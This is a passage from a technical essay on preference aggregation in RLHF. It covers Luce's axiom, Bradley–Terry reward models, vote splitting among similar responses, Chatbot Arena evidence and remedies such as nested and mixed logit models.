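This rule still makes Ann a dictator, as we would expect from Arrow's theorem. Scores always produce a ranking, so the theorem applies to any score-based rule that satisfies the order version, accepts every profile over three or more options and respects unanimous preferences. Every such rule has a dictator, so weakening the condition from odds to order gains very little.

### A related theorem and a way around it

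In *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions* (in a 1985/86 yearbook), Pattanaik and Barrett prove a closely related theorem about a model in which both the individuals and the group have choice probabilities. They assume the probabilistic counterpart of Arrow's IIA. They also require the choice probabilities of every individual and of the group to satisfy regularity and a version of Luce's axiom that applies only when no pairwise choice is certain. Finally, they require that if every individual chooses *a* over *b* with probability at least *t*, the group does too.

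They conclude that the group copies the same person's choice probabilities on every menu. In a note in the article, they warn against confusing the principle behind Luce's axiom with the "entirely different property" that Arrow introduced.

Their result is a dictatorship rather than a rule that ignores everyone, because their inputs contain more information. My proof above varies people's views of *a* against *c* while holding their views of *b* fixed. That isn't possible here if everyone's probabilities are positive, because each person's probabilities also satisfy Luce's axiom, so their odds of *a* over *b* and of *b* over *c* determine their odds of *a* over *c*.

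If no individual is ever certain, averaging everyone's log-odds meets all of Pattanaik and Barrett's requirements without a dictator. Suppose Ann's odds of choosing *a* over *b* are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 4. The group's odds are the square root of 9 × ¼, or 1.5, whatever either of them thinks of *c*. Each person's log-odds for *a* over *c* equal the sum of their log-odds for *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*. The averages add up in the same way, so the group satisfies Luce's axiom.

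This procedure is equivalent to fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator and averaging the scores. Pooling everyone's labels instead averages the probabilities. Ann chooses *a* 90% of the time and Bob 20%, so pooling gives 55%, or odds of only 1.22.

The procedure breaks down as people approach certainty. Someone who chooses *a* over *b* 99.9% of the time has log-odds of 6.9, enough to outweigh 17 people who each choose *b* 60% of the time. If Ann always chooses *a* and Bob always chooses *b*, their log-odds are plus and minus infinity, which have no average. Pattanaik and Barrett's theorem covers such people, and its proof relies on them. For a developer, the practical obstacle would probably be getting enough labels from each annotator to estimate that person's scores.

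### When the Bradley–Terry model is correct

The reversal of red and blue depends on the model being wrong about the population. Halpern and colleagues call a Bradley–Terry model "correctly specified" if there are scores *u* for which the population's own pairwise shares satisfy

P(*a* ≻ *b*) = σ(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))

for every pair. In that case, setting *r* equal to *u* minimizes the loss on all the pairs at once, and the only other solutions add the same constant to every score. The fitted gap is then

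*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = log [P(*a* ≻ *b*) / P(*b* ≻ *a*)],

which depends only on how people rank *a* against *b*. If the model is correct both before and after people change their minds about other options, the gap stays the same. The fitted order also agrees with the majority on every pair, so there are no majority cycles.

This is compatible with the impossibility result because it restricts which profiles can occur. The proof uses profiles in which everyone ranks *b* last. In those profiles, *b*'s pairwise shares are all zero, which no finite scores can produce.

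One person's change of ranking can break the agreement. The model fits the first of the two six-person populations exactly, with *a* 0.69 ahead of both other options. If one of the people who rank the options *b a c* switches to *b c a*, the shares no longer obey the product rule, and the fitted gap between *a* and *b* falls to 0.45. The model then predicts that 61% of people prefer *a* to *b*, although the true share is still two-thirds. It still places *a* above *b*, so this change violates only the odds version of Arrow's IIA.

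Dong and colleagues measure departures from the correct case by adding the log-odds of *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a* for a triple. If one set of scores fits all three shares, the sum is 0. In profile 2 of the colors example, the log-odds of blue over green and of green over red are both 0.41, and the log-odds of red over blue are −0.41, so the sum is 0.41.

A larger or better network doesn't remove this kind of error. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's loss above the unavoidable minimum into two parts. The first comes from giving different responses the same internal representation, which hides real differences between them. The second comes from pairwise shares that no single set of scores can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part, but it also distinguishes more responses, which can expose more cycles and so increase the second. In their experiments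 with preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

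## Do people's judgments of text satisfy Luce's axiom?

People's judgments of text apparently don't satisfy Luce's axiom exactly. In the largest study so far, people's votes separate similar language models more sharply than Bradley–Terry scores predict. But those votes can test only the product rule, and there is much less evidence about menus of three or more answers.

### The red bus and the blue bus

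The best-known objection to Luce's axiom comes from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Debreu imagined someone choosing between a piece by Debussy and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015) point out in *Average choice* that later writers used vehicles in the example instead.

In Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by bus. If the bus comes in two colors, red and blue, Luce's formula gives each of the three options a third of the choices, so the car's share falls from a half to a third. But the color of a bus shouldn't affect whether people drive, so it is more plausible that the car keeps its half and the two buses split the rest. The odds of the car over the red bus then rise from 1 to 2.

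The error in Luce's formula grows with the number of near-identical options. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a traveler who chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time, whatever the bus's color. Offered three buses of different colors and the train, this traveler still takes a bus 60% of the time, or 20% for each color. Luce's formula would predict 27% for each bus and 18% for the train.

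The buses are clones, options so alike that people treat them as nearly the same. Perfect clones, like "cat" and "feline" in the example from Xu and colleagues, lead to violations of Luce's axiom only when people choose from more than two options.

Near-clones can violate the product rule too. Suppose the blue bus is a few minutes faster than the red one, and say 95% of people choosing between the buses take the blue one. A few minutes may hardly matter when comparing either bus with a train, so perhaps the red bus beats the train 51% of the time and the blue bus beats it 53% of the time. But the product rule, applied to the 95% and 51% figures, implies that the blue bus should beat the train about 95% of the time.

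*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a model that allows for this. Each option has a utility, but the same difference in utility is more decisive when the options are more alike. The paper proves that pairwise choices fit the model if and only if they satisfy a condition called moderate transitivity. If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, each more than half the time, then *a* must beat *c* more often than the smaller of those two rates. The blue bus beats the train more than 51% of the time, as this condition requires.

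Experimenters soon tested choices like these. *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974) reprints a 1963 report of an experiment designed around Debreu's review. Bakshi and colleagues cite it along with several later studies, and say that people have long been found to tell similar options apart more sharply in pairwise choices.

### Related models on Chatbot Arena

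Versions of the same language model are close to being clones, so votes between them are a natural place to look for this pattern. Bakshi and colleagues examined 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast on Chatbot Arena between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they used the models' public names and documentation to sort every pair into one of four categories:

- versions of one model, such as two dated releases of GPT-4
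- sizes of one generation, such as Llama 3 with 70 billion and with 8 billion parameters
- other models from one lab
- unrelated models.

They then fitted Bradley–Terry scores with an extra multiplier *k* for each category:

log-odds of *a* over *b* = *k* · (*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)).

The multiplier is 1 for unrelated pairs by definition. If one score per model were enough, the multiplier would also be 1 for the other categories. A higher value means that votes are more one-sided than the scores imply.

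| Votes between | Main estimate (95% interval) | Ties included | Prompts reweighted | New scores each week | 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.21 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, results against other models imply that the larger Llama 3 should beat the smaller one 60.3% of the time. It won 64.7% of their 7,797 head-to-head votes, excluding ties, with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

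The same pattern appears without fitting the multipliers. Bakshi and colleagues also compared the log-odds in direct votes between two models with the log-odds implied by each model's record against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied log-odds on average, so the product rule worked well. The ratio was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes of the same model, and 1.10 for models from the same lab.

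### Ties, prompts and timing

The main estimates leave out ties, which could distort the comparison because related models tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues used a statistical model that includes ties as a third outcome, the figure for versions fell to 1.21, while the others barely changed. The size of the effect for versions therefore depends on how the analysis handles ties. The results also suggest that voters either see little difference between two versions or have a clear favorite.

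Related models might also receive different kinds of prompts than unrelated models do. Reweighting the votes to give every category the same mix of difficulty, language, coding and conversation length made almost no difference. The multipliers also stayed above 1 for both coding and non-coding prompts.

Timing is another possible problem, because Arena shows a new model especially often after its launch, frequently against its predecessor. The results hardly changed when each model was given a new score every week, so that the analysis compared only votes from the same week. Dropping every model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

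The replication used 135,634 votes on 53 newer models from April to July 2025. All three multipliers were again above 1, and together they differed clearly from Bradley–Terry (*p* = 0.004). The evidence for each multiplier on its own was weak. In an analysis limited to pairs with at least 50 votes, each interval reached 1 or came very close to it. The newer data contain about a thirteenth as many votes as the original data, so they fit both the original estimates and a somewhat smaller effect.

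This has little effect on the leaderboard because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2024 scores for relatedness, no two versions or sizes of the same model swapped places. The average model moved by 2.2 points on Arena's scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Predicted results between related models are less reliable. On held-out votes from 2024, the predicted log-odds were about 9% too close to even. This matters to a lab checking whether a new version is better than the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between two versions estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. If the lab instead uses votes against other models and converts the scores to a win rate with plain Bradley–Terry, an error of about 2.5 points remains however many votes it collects. A correction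 learned on older votes did not demonstrably improve predictions of which newer model would win, so collecting direct votes seems a better remedy.

### From two answers to three

Arena always shows two answers, so its votes cannot reveal whether a third would change the odds between them.

The classical model that links pairwise votes to longer menus is the nested logit, which groups similar options into "nests". Each nest has a number λ between 0 and 1, with lower values for more similar options. When *a* and *b* belong to the same nest and are the only options,

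P(*a* beats *b*) = σ((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / λ).

This is the equation for related models with *k* = 1/λ, so a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a λ of 0.73. On a longer menu, the nest competes with outside options as a single unit, with a weight of

(Σ e^(*r*(*a*)/λ))^λ,

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. Suppose the car and both buses have a score of 0. The car's weight is 1 and the buses' combined weight is 2^λ. If λ is 1, the car gets a third of the choices, as Luce's formula predicts. As λ approaches 0, the car's share approaches a half, as Debreu argued it should. With a λ of 0.73, its share is about 38%.

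The nested logit thus predicts that if votes between two models are unusually decisive, those two will also take votes mainly from each other when voters choose among more than two options. Other choice models could fit the same pairwise votes without predicting this, so the prediction needs a separate test.

Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's axiom with language models as judges, since they could control which answers the judges saw. Eight models answered 200 prompts from Arena. Four other models picked the best of two or three anonymous answers, making 138,400 judgments in all.

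Let *a* and *b* be answers from related models and *t* an answer from an unrelated one. The judge chooses from the menu *a*, *b*, *t* and from the menu *a*, *u*, *t*, where *u* comes from an unrelated model about as strong as *b*'s. Luce's axiom requires the odds of *t* over *a* to be the same on both menus. If *b* takes votes mainly from *a*, the odds will be higher on the menu with *b*.

With choices pooled over prompts, the log-odds were 0.10 higher when *b* was present (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which would turn even odds into about 1.11 to 1. The average shift was positive for every judge. For answers of equal strength, the nested logit gives a shift of (1 − λ) · log 2, so 0.10 corresponds to a λ of about 0.86 and a multiplier of about 1.17, which is within the range of the multipliers from Arena.

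However, pooling across prompts can make the odds change with the menu even when the choices on each prompt satisfy Luce's axiom. This can happen if related models do well on the same prompts, just as it can when annotators have different tastes in length. Related models' win rates were correlated across prompts, at 0.35 for versions and 0.27 for sizes, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models.

Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each prompt. The average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges still had clear shifts of 0.12, but the other two had slightly negative ones. So the test shows a violation for choices pooled over many prompts, but it is uncertain whether there is one for a fixed set of answers. The judges were language models, and people may choose differently.

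### What people's ratings add

The PRISM dataset has human judgments of larger menus. Its 1,396 participants wrote prompts, saw up to four answers on one screen, and rated each from 1 to 100. The answers came from 21 models available in late 2023.

Bakshi and colleagues asked whether people who rate one model's answer higher than that model's usual rating also do so for a related model's answer on the same screen. The correlation was 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for sizes of the same model, and 0.33 for other models from the same lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. This is evidence against the assumption of independent noise in the usual derivation of Luce's formula.

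The evidence from the choices themselves is weaker. Bakshi and colleagues treated the highest-rated answer as the person's choice and estimated how much the presence of a related answer changed the log-odds between the other two. The shift for versions was 0.17, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.39, and the shifts for sizes and labs were close to zero. Only Claude 2.0 and 2.1, one of two pairs of versions in the data, showed a clear shift, of 0.40.

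For reward models, the most relevant evidence would be people's judgments of several answers to the same prompt. Bakshi and colleagues looked for such evidence in OpenAI's 2020 release of 177,467 comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, but they consider the result inconclusive. Comparisons between two samples from one model had a multiplier of 1.17 relative to comparisons between a human summary and a model's, but separate estimates from the training and validation data were 1.02 and 1.08. Votes between model summaries were also less decisive when the summaries were closer in meaning, the opposite of the pattern on Arena.

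### Four explanations

One explanation for the Arena results is that people compare similar answers on the few details in which they differ. If both answers have the same structure and tone, a voter's feelings about structure and tone cancel out, and a small difference in accuracy can decide the vote. In Thurstone's model with normal noise, this means that the noise in the voter's impressions of the two answers is correlated. A multiplier of 1.37 would require a correlation of 0.47, assuming no correlation for unrelated answers.

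If this explanation is right, votes should be more decisive when answers are more alike, and Bakshi and colleagues broadly found this. In the 2025 data, the multiplier rose by about 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and after accounting for wording, it hardly mattered whether the models were related. In a 2024 sample, similar formatting was the best predictor, but family relationships still mattered. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both. These are only correlations, and two models from one family share much besides their wording.

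Varied prompts could produce the same multipliers without any special treatment of similar answers. Suppose model *a* is slightly better than model *b* on every prompt, with log-odds of 0.4, so it wins 59.9% of the votes between them. Both are good at coding and bad at poetry. Against an unrelated model *c*, the log-odds are:

| | Coding prompts | Poetry prompts | Win rate over equal numbers of both |
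|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *c* | 1.2 | −0.8 | 53.9% |
| *b* against *c* | 0.8 | −1.2 | 46.1% |

By the product rule, the pooled figures imply that *a* beats *b* 57.8% of the time. The actual rate is 59.9%, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.27, almost the same as Arena's figure for sizes, even though the votes on each kind of prompt fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. Averaging over prompts moves the win rates of *a* and *b* against *c* toward 50% but does not change how often *a* beats *b*.

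Disagreement among voters would have the same effect. If we relabel the two columns "voters who like the style that *a* and *b* share" and "voters who dislike it", every number stays the same. We therefore cannot use pooled votes to distinguish these two explanations from each other, or from a real multiplier of 1.27 in each person's judgments.

The fourth explanation is limited attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a vote between *a* and *b* as

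η + β · (*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)),

where *R* is how good the evaluator would find each answer after careful thought. The number β measures how much attention the difference gets, and η covers habits such as picking the first or more familiar-looking answer. Both can vary from pair to pair. A nearly even split might then mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few evaluators notice.

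Bradley–Terry fits perfectly if β is the same for every pair and η is zero, but uneven attention can make it rank the options wrongly. In an example adapted from Xing, *A* is better than *B*, and *B* is better than *C*, but only the difference between *B* and *C* is easy to see. *A* beats each of the others 59.9% of the time, and *B* beats *C* 88.1% of the time. *B*'s win rates add up to 1.28 and *A*'s to 1.20. The fitted scores have the same order as these totals, so *B* ranks first even though most evaluators prefer *A* to *B*.

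Xing also tested the product rule on 15,001 Arena votes among 32 models, without using information about which models were related. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds between pairs unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave an average of 2.5%, and the excess was unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.008). This is further evidence that the product rule fails, though the failure is small. After allowing for noise, Bradley–Terry loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss is worth one bit. Xing does not treat the result as proof that limited attention is the cause, since pooling prompts and voters could also produce it.

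Bakshi and colleagues argue that attention predicts the wrong pattern for related models. If similar answers are hard to tell apart, votes between them should be less decisive, but they are more decisive. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but less against a version in which similar answers get more attention because they are easier to compare line by line. Xing proves that, with no restrictions on η, any values of *R* are compatible with any pairwise votes, so the theory needs further assumptions before votes can refute it.

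| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison on few details | The effect remains when one person judges fixed answers to one prompt | Similar wording goes with decisive votes, but the shift within prompts is unclear |
| Varied prompts | The effect disappears when the prompt is fixed | The judges' shift falls from 0.10 to 0.03, but separate scores for 20 topics do not remove the multipliers on Arena |
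| Divided voters | The effect disappears within each voter | Arena's votes cannot test this |
| Limited attention | Votes become more decisive when evaluators have more time or help | The product rule fails, but related models get more decisive votes, not less |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The result for 20 topics is weaker evidence against the second than it seems, because prompts still vary a great deal within a topic. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need the same people to judge the same answers repeatedly, both in pairs and on longer menus. Arena has only one vote on each prompt, from one person, on one menu.

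### How much data a test needs

Even a well-designed experiment would need many judgments. Suppose three answers each get about a third of the choices, and replacing one of them shifts the log-odds between the other two by 0.10, as in the test with judges. An experimenter would need about 9,400 choices from each menu to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level. The problem is worse for unpopular answers. Ahn and colleagues show that the estimated odds between two options can have an arbitrarily large variance if one is much less popular.

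That calculation is for one known pair of menus. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove that a test that must detect any sufficiently large violation of Luce's axiom, wherever it occurs, requires a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and 20 can form more than a million, so a violation could occur in many places. If the test looks only for violations among pairs, the number of choices required grows roughly in proportion to the number of options.

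Bakshi and colleagues simplified their problem further by assuming in advance that any violations would be among related models. This left only three multipliers to estimate, but it means their test could miss violations with some other cause.

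## What goes wrong when a reward model assumes Luce's axiom?

If annotators choose from three or more responses at a time, a reward model that assumes Luce's axiom can rank a response above one that most people prefer. Similar responses split the votes of the people who like them, so each gets a smaller share, and under Luce's formula a smaller share means a lower score. Xu and colleagues were apparently the first to describe this problem for RLHF. They also found that some training methods fail even when annotators compare only two responses.

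### Two types of people, two types of message

Xu and colleagues start with the example in which adding "feline" to a menu of "dog" and "cat" doubles the odds of "dog" over "cat". They generalize it to a population with two types of people and two types of message. Each person wants a message of their own type but has no preference among messages of that type, so they pick one at random. For example, conservatives and liberals might each want political commentary that matches their views.

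Suppose 60% of people are type 1. Messages *a* and *a′* are type 1, and *b* is type 2.

| Menu | *a* | *a′* | *b* | Fitted lead of *a* over *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 60% | – | 40% | log(3/2) = 0.41 |
| *a*, *a′*, *b* | 30% | 30% | 40% | −log(4/3) = −0.29 |

A model fitted to the pair correctly favors *a*. A model fitted to the menu of three favors *b*, although the same 60% of people still want a type 1 message. In general, if the menu has *n*₁ messages of type 1 and *n*₂ of type 2, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people of each type, the fitted lead of type 1 is

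log(*p*₁ / *p*₂) − log(*n*₁ / *n*₂).

The developer wants only the first term. The second term penalizes a type of message for being common on the menu, and it disappears when the menu has equal numbers of both types.

### When the failure occurs

In practice the starting model generates the menus, so their makeup varies. Let ζ be the probability that it produces a type 1 message, and *m* the number of messages on each menu. Menus with only one type say nothing about which type is better. On the remaining menus, the average fraction of type 1 messages is

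*F*(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^*m*) / (1 − ζ^*m* − (1 − ζ)^*m*).

Xu and colleagues prove that, for menus of three or more, reward learning favors type 2 if *p*₁ is less than *F*(ζ). In other words, type 1 loses if it gets a smaller share of the choices than of the places on the menu. In their simulation, 60% of people want type 1 and the starting model produces it 80% of the time, which gives these thresholds:

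| Messages on the menu | Share of people who must want type 1 for it to win |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 78% |

Pairs give the right answer because a mixed pair always has one message of each type. Menus of three produce an exact tie in this case, and longer menus favor the less popular type. The threshold rises with ζ on any menu of three or more, so the failure is more likely when the starting model already produces mostly what people want.

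The same condition applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats (1/β) log(π(*y*)/π_base(*y*)) as the reward of response *y*, because π is the fully tuned policy for that reward. Fitting this reward to choices from longer menus therefore leads to the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policy's probability of producing type 1 messages falls to zero as the data grow. The result is this extreme partly because their setup multiplies the reward by the number of labels, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model matters less as labels are added. With a fixed penalty, the size of the drop depends on β. If the fitted reward is 0.29 higher for type 2, a policy that starts with 80% type 1 messages falls to 75% when β is 1 and to 18% when β is 10.

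### Methods that fail even on pairs

Some methods use the log-probability of a response, log π(*y*), as its reward. One is inclusive learning, which is meant to make a policy reflect the variety of people's preferences. In the two-type population, the policy should produce type 1 messages 60% of the time.

From pairs, the policy learns that each type 1 message should be 1.5 times as probable as each type 2 message. If there are 10 possible type 1 messages and *N* possible type 2 messages, the total probability of type 1 is

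(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + *N*) = 15 / (15 + *N*).

This is 60% when *N* is 10, 13% when *N* is 100, and 1.5% when *N* is 1,000. (The formula ignores the penalty for drifting, which has little effect when there are many labels.) The policy fits the pairwise labels perfectly. The error comes from applying Luce's formula to a menu of every possible message, where 60% of people would still choose type 1.

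DPO avoids this error on pairs because it divides by the starting model's probability. If the starting model spreads the same total probability over ten times as many messages, each has a tenth of the probability, and the division cancels the difference.

Sequence likelihood calibration trains the policy to give the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one by some margin. It has the same flaw as inclusive learning. Xu and colleagues predict, but don't test, that both methods will favor long answers. Suppose most people prefer an idea that takes ten words to express over one that takes a thousand. There are far more ways to phrase the long idea, so the policy will tend to produce it.

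*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes SimPO, a newer method that also omits the starting model. But SimPO uses the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), so the calculation above doesn't apply to it directly.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a neural network trained in the usual way makes the mistake. They sampled answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short "no", while GPT-4 added details such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project.

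GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each query, it was instructed to choose either as someone who wanted to learn more (probability 0.7) or as someone who wanted a concise answer (probability 0.3). It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it chose from two answers or four.

The two training sets had 800 queries each. In one, every query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, while in the other it had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, then predicted the annotators' choices on 1,000 new pairs, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer.

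| | Trained on pairs | Trained on menus of four |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs | About 70% | Below 50% |
| Answers that usually get the higher score | GPT-4's | GPT-3.5's |

We can predict this reversal from the choice shares. On a menu of four, the GPT-3.5 answer gets about 30% of the choices and each GPT-4 answer about 23%, so Luce's formula puts GPT-3.5 ahead by log(9/7), or about 0.25.

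Xu and colleagues' explanation contains an error. They imagine an annotator who chooses the concise answer over an informative one two-fifths of the time, and say that under Luce's axiom this share would rise to two-thirds if the menu had three informative answers. It would actually fall to two-elevenths, because the odds against each informative answer would stay at 2 to 3. Two-thirds is correct for the reverse inference. If the annotator chooses the concise answer two-fifths of the time from the menu of four, and each informative answer one-fifth of the time, Luce's axiom implies that they would choose the concise answer from a pair two-thirds of the time. A reward model trained on the longer menus wrongly makes this inference.

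The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary reward model can reproduce the error, but weak evidence about how often this would happen in practice. The annotators' instructions built in the two types, and the answers differed in an obvious way that the reward model could easily learn. Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results, but they report results for only one prompt.

The result also depends on how many answers in each menu come from each model. With two answers from each, GPT-4's expected lead would have been log(7/3), or 0.85, the same as with pairs. With three from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, the menus would have exaggerated GPT-4's lead instead of reversing it.

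Real responses may also split votes much less than perfect clones do. Adding a perfect clone of *a* raises the log-odds of *b* over *a* by log 2, or 0.69. In Bakshi and colleagues' test with three-answer menus, related answers shifted the log-odds by only 0.10, even with choices pooled over prompts.

### Do "soft choice" models satisfy the axiom?

Xu and colleagues say that two of their three choice models satisfy Luce's axiom, but of those two, only the standard logit model does so in general. The other, which they call the soft choice model, averages the choice probabilities of different types of people, with each type choosing by Luce's formula using its own scores. It is therefore a mixture of Luce choosers, like the annotators who preferred short or long answers, and such mixtures usually violate the axiom.

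Their own two-type population is a limiting case of the soft choice model. Suppose half of people love dogs and half love cats, and each person gives a message they like *k* times the weight of a message they don't. The odds of "dog" over "cat" are even when those are the only two messages, whatever the value of *k*. The results for all three messages are different:

| *k* | "Dog" chosen from all three | Odds of "dog" over "cat" |
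|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 1 |
| 9 | 43.5% | 1.54 |
| 99 | 49.3% | 1.94 |
| Limit as *k* grows | 50% | 2 |

Only the first row, where everyone has the same preferences, satisfies the axiom. Xu and colleagues use the population in the last row to show that the axiom fails.

The propositions don't depend on the mistaken statement. But anyone who believed it would rule out a natural remedy, a mixture of logit models, because they would expect the mixture to have the same problem as a single logit model.

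### Which training methods are at risk

Most developers train only on direct comparisons of two responses, using a Bradley–Terry reward model or DPO, and so avoid this kind of vote splitting. Raheja and Pochhi list Bradley–Terry as the preference model behind standard RLHF, DPO and several other common methods. These developers still face the other problems with pairwise data, such as scores that follow the Borda count when people disagree.

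However, longer menus do occur. Xu and colleagues mention products in which a language model suggests several replies to a human agent who is helping a customer. The agent picks one or writes another, and the developer can train on the choice. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) notes that OpenAI collected rankings of several responses to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but split each ranking into all its possible pairs.

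The risk depends on what annotators report and how the developer uses it. Take the menu of *a*, *a′* and *b* again, with 60% of people wanting type 1, and suppose people rank messages they like equally in random order. The fitted lead of *a* over *b* is then:

| Data and loss | Lead of *a* over *b* |
|---|---|
| Direct comparisons of *a* and *b* | 0.41 |
| Favorite of the three, with Luce's formula | −0.29 |
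| Favorite of the three, converted into pairs | −0.29 |
| Complete rankings, converted into pairs | 0.41 |
| Complete rankings, with the Plackett–Luce model | 0.69 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a longer menu into pairwise comparisons might give more robust results, but warn that it may have other flaws. In this case, counting the chosen message as beating each of the others leaves *b* with the same lead, because *a* beats *b* on 30% of menus and *b* beats *a* on 40%. Complete rankings work better because they also show that people who choose *a* prefer *a′* to *b*.

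Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to complete rankings gets the order right here but exaggerates the gap. A type 1 person ranks both type 1 messages above *b*, and the model counts this one preference as two pieces of evidence against *b*. The bias now favors whichever type has more messages on the menu. Even if only 45% of people wanted type 1, the model would put it slightly ahead.

Developers use losses of this kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends Plackett–Luce reward models, partly because ranking five responses is faster than labeling all ten pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses Plackett–Luce to train simulated robots from rankings of segments of their behavior, with a vision-language model supplying the preferences.

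These losses can work well when the labels don't come from people with opposed tastes. Tang and Feng fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on menus of up to five responses. Their version of DPO, which uses Luce's formula for choices from longer menus, won 35.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 32.6% for standard DPO and 29.6% for DPO on pairs derived from annotations of the top two responses. But the experiment could not reveal the failure that Xu and colleagues describe, because a single reward model supplied every label.

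Tang and Feng got their best results with a model that violates Luce's axiom. In this model, the probability of choosing a response depends only on its rank among those on the menu. Using this model would not by itself prevent vote splitting. If people choose *a*, *a′* and *b* 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, the best-fitting version of the model still ranks *b* first.

### Grouping similar responses

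A developer who knows which responses are near-copies could show annotators only one of each, or use a nested logit that puts them in the same group. With *a* and *a′* in one nest, the fitted lead of *a* over *b* becomes

log(3/2) − λ log 2,

where a lower λ means that the two messages are closer substitutes. The correct lead of 0.41 requires a λ of 0, and *b* still comes out ahead if λ is above 0.585. For example, the 0.73 implied by Chatbot Arena votes between versions of one model would leave *b* ahead by 0.10. A rough correction may therefore be too small.

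The developer also needs to know which responses to group, which Bakshi and colleagues point out cannot be determined from pairwise votes alone. They hypothesize that reward models may need a similar adjustment, since training pairs can include two samples from the same policy.

### Modeling differences between people

Another remedy is to model people's differing tastes directly with a mixed logit model, which has the same form as the soft choice model. With two types of people, it can match Xu and colleagues' shares for both the pair and the menu of three as closely as desired.

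The difficulty is learning the mixture from the data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study a model in which each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ between people. Suppose half of the population has the weights *w* and the other half has the opposite weights, −*w*. If the difference in score between two responses is *d* for the first group, it is −*d* for the second, and the average preference is

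½σ(*d*) + ½σ(−*d*) = ½.

Every pair is evenly split, however strong the two groups' tastes are. If each person labels only one pair, no amount of data can distinguish this population from one that is indifferent about everything.

Choices from three responses can reveal differences in people's weights, as they did in the earlier example with short, medium and long answers. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem that, under mild conditions, one choice per person from a set of three responses is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, given enough people and sufficiently varied responses.

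The training method EM-DPO assumes a fixed number of hidden annotator types. It alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and training a separate policy for each type, giving more weight to labels from annotators who probably belong to it. A developer can keep the separate policies or combine them into one that limits how much reward any type loses relative to its own policy.

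The method uses several labels from each annotator. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when labels are anonymous, no method that minimizes an average loss can reliably estimate how much people differ in their reward for one response over another.

Some mixed logits don't address vote splitting. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) multiply the difference in reward between two responses by a random positive number, which varies the strength of preferences but not their direction. They report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance on one of the two language models they trained. But because everyone shares the same underlying order, the method cannot represent a population in which some people prefer dogs and others prefer cats. They cite a theorem that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model (any model in which people pick the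 option with the highest randomly varying utility), but this requires a richer mixture than one that varies only the strength.

### Modeling correlated tastes

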